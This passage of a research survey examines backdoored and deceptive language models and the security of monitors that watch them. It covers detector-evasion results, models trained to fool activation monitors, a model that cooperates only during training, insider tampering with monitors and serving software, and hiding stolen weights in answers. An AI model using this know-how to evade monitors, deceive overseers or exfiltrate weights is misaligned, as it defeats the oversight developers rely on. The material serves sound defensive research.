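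The proof starts with a function whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function gives the same answers except at the trigger, where it gives the opposite answer. Scrambling the program hides both the key and the exception. To win, the defender would have to know the correct answer for the trigger input, but without the key, both answers look equally plausible. A defender with unlimited time could find the evidence in the program, but no efficient method can extract it.

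### From the game to real networks

Neither the positive nor the negative result settles what happens with a trained language model. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a model with eight billion weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that change the model's output on fewer than about one in several billion inputs. A long secret password might be that rare, but a trigger such as the user being a software engineer, which the functional attribution tests used, is far too common.

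The impossibility result concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network is hard to interpret in a looser sense. Real attackers can also choose their own triggers, unlike attackers in the game. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well a given detector works against a given kind of attacker.

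### Backdoors trained to pass a detector

Min and colleagues tested Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, which scores abnormal changes from layer to layer, against an attacker who trained a backdoor with full knowledge of the detector. They increased the pressure to avoid detection in steps from 0, where the attacker ignored the detector, to 5. The table shows the share of triggered inputs missed by the full detector and by a version that reads only one layer.

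| Pressure | Single-word trigger (BadNet), full / one layer | Phrase trigger (Sleeper), full / one layer | Instruction trigger (VPI), full / one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 1 | 0% / 27.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% / 97.0% | 2.0% / 98.5% | 0% / 35.0% |
| 5 | 16.5% / 90.0% | 4.0% / 97.0% | 76.5% / 100% |

With no pressure to evade detection, the one-layer and full detectors performed equally well, so a test on fixed backdoors would have given no reason to prefer the more complicated full detector. Under the strongest pressure, the one-layer version missed at least 90% of triggered inputs for every backdoor, while the full detector did much better on two of the three. This supports the researchers' argument that an attacker finds it harder to look normal at every layer than at one.

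They also suggest that attackers reach a limit, because more pressure would stop the backdoor from working reliably. The single-word and phrase triggers fit this explanation, since their results barely changed between settings 2 and 5, but the instruction trigger does not. Testing only up to setting 2 would have made it seem the easiest of the three to catch, yet at setting 5 about three-quarters of its inputs got through. The experiment covered only one model, Llama-3-8B, and one kind of planted behaviour, so other backdoors might break the detector sooner.

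Functional attribution uses the model's parameters instead of its activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests it on a model whose trainer had deliberately made triggered and clean activations hard to separate. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.000 on this model, while four activation-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.365, 0.660, 0.853 and 0.910. The lowest is well below chance, so that detector usually rated triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones.

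This is good evidence that an attacker who hides from one kind of detector can remain visible to another. It is weaker evidence that functional attribution is robust, because the trainer optimised the backdoor to evade only activation-based detectors. The paper does not test a backdoor trained against functional attribution itself, which would be the fair comparison. The perfect score, like the zeros in the top row of the fingerprinting table, is therefore a result against an attacker who was not trying to evade the detector being tested.

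### When the model is the attacker

*Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can learn to evade activation monitors that were not used in their training. The researchers trained the models to do this deliberately, to test whether it was possible, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces the ability.

Christiano and colleagues designed their game partly as an analogy for this attacker. The original function stands for a cooperative model, and the backdoored one for a model that cooperates only when it recognises that it is in training. The trigger stands for an input on which the second model stops cooperating. Defence is possible in the game because the backdoored function must misbehave on randomly chosen inputs. Christiano and colleagues point out that the analogy fails here, because the second model need not follow this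 rule.

A defence that learns a cleaner copy of the suspect model is also less convincing here. If ordinary learning produced the deceptive model, learning from its behaviour might produce another deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the computation by which the model decides whether it is in training, but they have few examples of such defences.

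Unlike the defender in the game, the developer has access to the training data and the whole training process. In the impossibility proof, a defender who had the original secret key could easily identify the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training records might similarly help with a real network, and they propose studying versions of the game in which the defender receives these records.

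## Do detectors hold against an insider?

An attacker who writes prompts or poisons training data still has to get past the monitor, but someone who administers the serving system, or an outsider who steals an administrator's credentials, may be able to switch it off, change what it treats as normal or delete its alarms. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access who might misuse, steal or maliciously modify a developer's models, out of grievance or ideology, or on behalf of a foreign state. According to the same paper, even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with an intelligence service.

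Researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a concern that one person or a small group could gain covert influence over highly capable models by interfering with their development. It adds that nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice, and that some researchers expect security measures to prevent it. Steering a running model, by contrast, is technically routine, so the main uncertainty about direct edits is whether the operator can keep control of who makes them.

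### What each approach has to trust

*ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, states a standard security assumption: "the monitor must be outside the attacker's reach or it protects nothing." The attacker it considers can alter documents and sensor readings, but not the calibration data or the monitor's code. Most tests of activation monitors implicitly rely on the same assumption. The table lists what an operator must protect from an insider under each approach.

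| What must be trusted | Distance from normal | Aimed detector | Checking the reasons | Asking the model | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data | Clean examples | Labelled attacks or listed directions | Trusted examples | Examples used to train or test its reports | Honest runs that set the tolerance |
| Thresholds | Distance cut-off | Probe cut-off | Score cut-off | Rule for treating an answer as an alarm | Tolerance for rounding error |
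| Code that reads activations | Yes | Yes | Yes, or code that measures losses | Code that asks the question and reads the answer | Yes, on both sides |
| Reference copy | None | Original model, if the method uses weight changes | Imitation model or altered copies, in some methods | None, unless a separate model does the checking | Weights and serving software |
| Logs | Scores and alarms | Scores and alarms | Outputs, scores and alarms | Questions and answers | Inputs, outputs, settings and approved edits |
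| Response to an alarm | Software that blocks the answer, or a reviewer | The same | Usually a reviewer, because the check is slow | Software outside the model | Usually an investigator, after delivery |

Malicious changes to calibration data and thresholds are easy to overlook because staff have good reasons to change both. In the MOOD experiments, adding 20 harmless conversations removed most of the false alarms on Swahili. An insider could hide something harmful with an equally small addition, or by changing the threshold, which is a single number.

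The code that reads activations is harder to isolate. The vLLM plug-in by Ko and colleagues has two components that capture internal values and one that steers the model. A configuration file determines which layers the plug-in reads or changes, and individual requests can override the steering settings. The captured values may pass through files on disk before analysis. Anyone who controls the configuration or those files can influence what the monitor receives, even if the detector is sound.

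Recomputation depends less on the serving system but heavily on the logs. If an insider adds a false entry to the list of approved edits, the trusted copy will reproduce the unauthorised edit, and the comparison will not detect it.

A detector also depends on the people who respond to its alarms, because a dishonest reviewer can dismiss a real one. *ConfGuard* also treats forcing the system to stop and ask a person as an attack, because enough unnecessary interruptions prevent the system from doing useful work.

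### An audit of steering frameworks

*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) audits eight open-source frameworks for steering language models. Users of these frameworks can download add-ons made by other people, such as a vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often.

| Feature | Frameworks with it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Digital signatures | 0 |
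| Hash checks | 0 |
| Add-ons can read and write the residual stream at any layer | 8 |
| Limit on the size of an edit | 0 |
| Add-ons can access files | 7 |
| Loading an add-on can run arbitrary code | 4 |
| Identity checks or output filtering during use | 0 |

A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. A user can also compare a file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with a trusted value. Without a signature or a trusted hash, a user cannot tell whether someone has replaced a published steering vector.

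Steering requires write access, so the more serious problem is that the frameworks don't limit the strength of an edit or restrict an add-on to the layers it needs. The count of four frameworks at risk of arbitrary code execution is less certain than the other counts, because the paper attributes this risk to pickle, a Python file format, but its table lists one of the four, EasySteer, as using other formats. The audit covers only public tools, so it doesn't show how large AI companies protect their own steering software.

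Yan and colleagues showed that an add-on could perform its advertised safety function while secretly promoting commercial brands. A defence they ran alongside the model reduced the attack's success by 80% in the configuration they tested. The defence could help a user who downloads a malicious add-on, but an insider with permission to install add-ons might be able to remove it.

### What a weight checksum misses

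An operator can check a model for tampering by hashing its weight file before loading it, because changing even one weight changes the hash. But the model's output also depends on the serving software, which the hash doesn't cover. If somebody alters that software to add a steering vector to a layer's output, the hash still matches. The check also misses any later change to the copy of the weights in memory.

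*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026), a study of machine-learning infrastructure, explains why this gap is hard to close. No single program can support every type of processor, so the programs that train and run models accept extensions from other developers. These extensions work directly on the numbers in memory because copying everything across a protective boundary would be slow. In ONNX Runtime's training mode, an extension can reach weights and gradients, while a plug-in for NVIDIA's TensorRT receives only the inputs to its own operation.

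The researchers built malicious extensions to test the risk, mainly during training. None of five malware scanners flagged them. This reflects a gap in the scanners' rules, since the researchers found no public rule for this kind of program. Signing has a more fundamental limitation, because it confirms which extension the operator installed but not what the extension does to the model's numbers.

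An operator also can't simply compare the running computation with an official version, because serving programs merge and rearrange operations to save time, and the result depends on the software version, the settings and the hardware. Rahaman and colleagues point out that no public registry of correct versions exists.

Tampering can still leave traces elsewhere in the system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend recording:

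- unexpected attempts to access the memory of the program that runs the model
- privileged access to the serving machines, and changes to model files
- changes to the settings that determine which model or software library loads
- uploads to the model store from any account other than the authorised build system
- models without a valid signature or a record of the build that produced them

These records can show how somebody got in, even if the activations look normal. The paper argues for monitoring but does not measure how many attacks these records would catch. An administrator may have legitimate reasons to do several of these things, so investigators would need to compare the records with a list of approved work.

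Rahaman and colleagues also suggest measuring from outside the software, by tracking energy use and the data that leaves the processor and comparing both with a trusted reference. Small changes could be lost in normal variation, and the researchers consider it an open question whether the method would work reliably.

### Protections and what each covers

An operator can require valid signatures on the serving program, the monitor, the steering vectors, the calibration data and the thresholds. This stops someone from quietly replacing a file, but it doesn't stop an authorised person from signing a bad one. Rahaman and colleagues also recommend disabling unused extension points and giving each extension access only to what it needs. This is difficult because legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as malicious ones.

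Hardware attestation gives evidence of which software a machine has started. The processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that the machine's administrator cannot read. Another computer checks the hash against an approved list and may withhold the decryption key for the model's weights if it doesn't match. In confidential computing, the processor also isolates and encrypts the program's memory to prevent the administrator from reading or changing it. Together, these measures can protect against swapped models, altered serving software and edits made from outside the protected program. They don't protect against misuse of a steering function already in the approved program, unless the attested software also restricts that function's settings.

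Attestation at start-up also gives little evidence of what happens later, so Zhang and colleagues recommend monitoring regular signals that confirm the isolation is still in place. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on AI that runs on phones and other small devices, notes that numerous studies have found ways around isolation. Data-centre hardware is different, so the review does not show how often isolation fails there. About half of the defences reviewed address the theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attacks. But a monitor needs the computation to be protected from tampering, and a system designed to keep weights secret does not necessarily do that.

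Under separate custody, the people who run the model cannot change the monitor, and vice versa. For example, a platform team could scan models that other teams deploy. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents an activation scanner intended for Google Kubernetes Engine, Google's service for running software on groups of machines. Separate custody protects the calibration data, thresholds and alarms. It does not fully protect the activations, because an insider may be able to falsify them on the machine that runs the model.

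With two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second authorised person accepts it. This suits thresholds, calibration data and steering settings, which change through a formal process. It fails if the two people collude or if one of them can bypass the process. To judge a steering vector, the second person also needs test results showing what it does to the model, because nobody can tell that by reading thousands of numbers.

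Recomputation by an independent party can detect changes to the serving software even when nobody knows how they were made. The party needs its own copy of the weights, its own software and reliable records of what to recompute. If it uses the operator's modified software, it may repeat the tampering. Giving the weights to an outside organisation gives thieves another place to steal them from, so a developer may prefer a separate internal team, though that team would be less independent.

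### A design with an insider in mind

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses recomputation against an attacker who fully controls the machine that runs the model and tries to steal the weights by hiding them, a little at a time, in ordinary-looking answers. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of the logged answers and determines which tokens an honest run could have produced from the same random seed.

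The check covers the choice of tokens, which matching activations alone cannot verify. If Aₜ is the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position t, the most information an attacker can hide is

Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

The attacker can hide nothing at a position with only one acceptable token, but can hide one bit at a position with two. In the experiments, rounding error left the choice open for about 2% of tokens. If each of those had two options, the attacker could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

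On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked attacker could send. With a terabyte of weights and about a terabyte of traffic a day, this would extend the theft from roughly one day to more than 200. The paper gives the false positive rate as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻²% in another, which would change the number of false alarms a security team has to review by a factor of 100.

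If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of about 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

Rinberg and colleagues state what must be trusted for the design to work and suggest how to protect it. The verifier can use simple, slow code that rarely changes, and separate teams can run several verifiers on isolated systems. A trusted device can sign a hash of every log entry, and other systems can keep copies of the hashes, so an attacker would have to break into several systems to change an old entry. The attacker must not be able to influence the random seeds or predict which answers the verifier will check. The verifier should send out little more than its decisions, because it also holds the weights.

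When the system raises an alarm, the security team can limit the traffic, isolate the machine and review its access records. The team also has to decide whether to count suspicious tokens per user, per request or per machine, because an insider on one machine could spread the stolen data over many users' answers.

The guarantee does not cover someone who physically steals a server or leaks data through another channel, such as response timing. The researchers expect the method to reveal other faults in the computation, but they did not test it on activation steering.

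### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested an activation monitor against an insider who can change the monitor. In the closest test, Rahaman and colleagues tried to detect their own malicious extension from summary statistics of each layer's activations and timing. The AUROC was 0.492, no better than guessing. This shows that collecting activation data from a compromised system is not enough by itself. A good probe or a full recomputation might still work, since the researchers describe their statistics as coarse.

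A proper test would give people the permissions of real jobs, such as serving engineer, steering researcher or alarm reviewer, and measure the detection rate separately for each. It would also count how many altered answers reach users before someone intervenes, because a dishonest reviewer can close an alarm without acting on it. It would include software updates, new hardware and approved steering to measure how often legitimate work triggers an alarm. Repeating the test with two or three people working together would show how much protection separate custody and two-person approval add.

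The test should also measure whether anyone notices when the monitor stops working. An independent team could make harmless edits at random times and check whether it receives an alarm for each one. If a working monitor catches 90% of such edits and its misses are independent, it will miss three in a row only 0.1% of the time. Three misses in a row would be a strong reason to inspect the monitor, provided the insider cannot tell the test edits from real ones.
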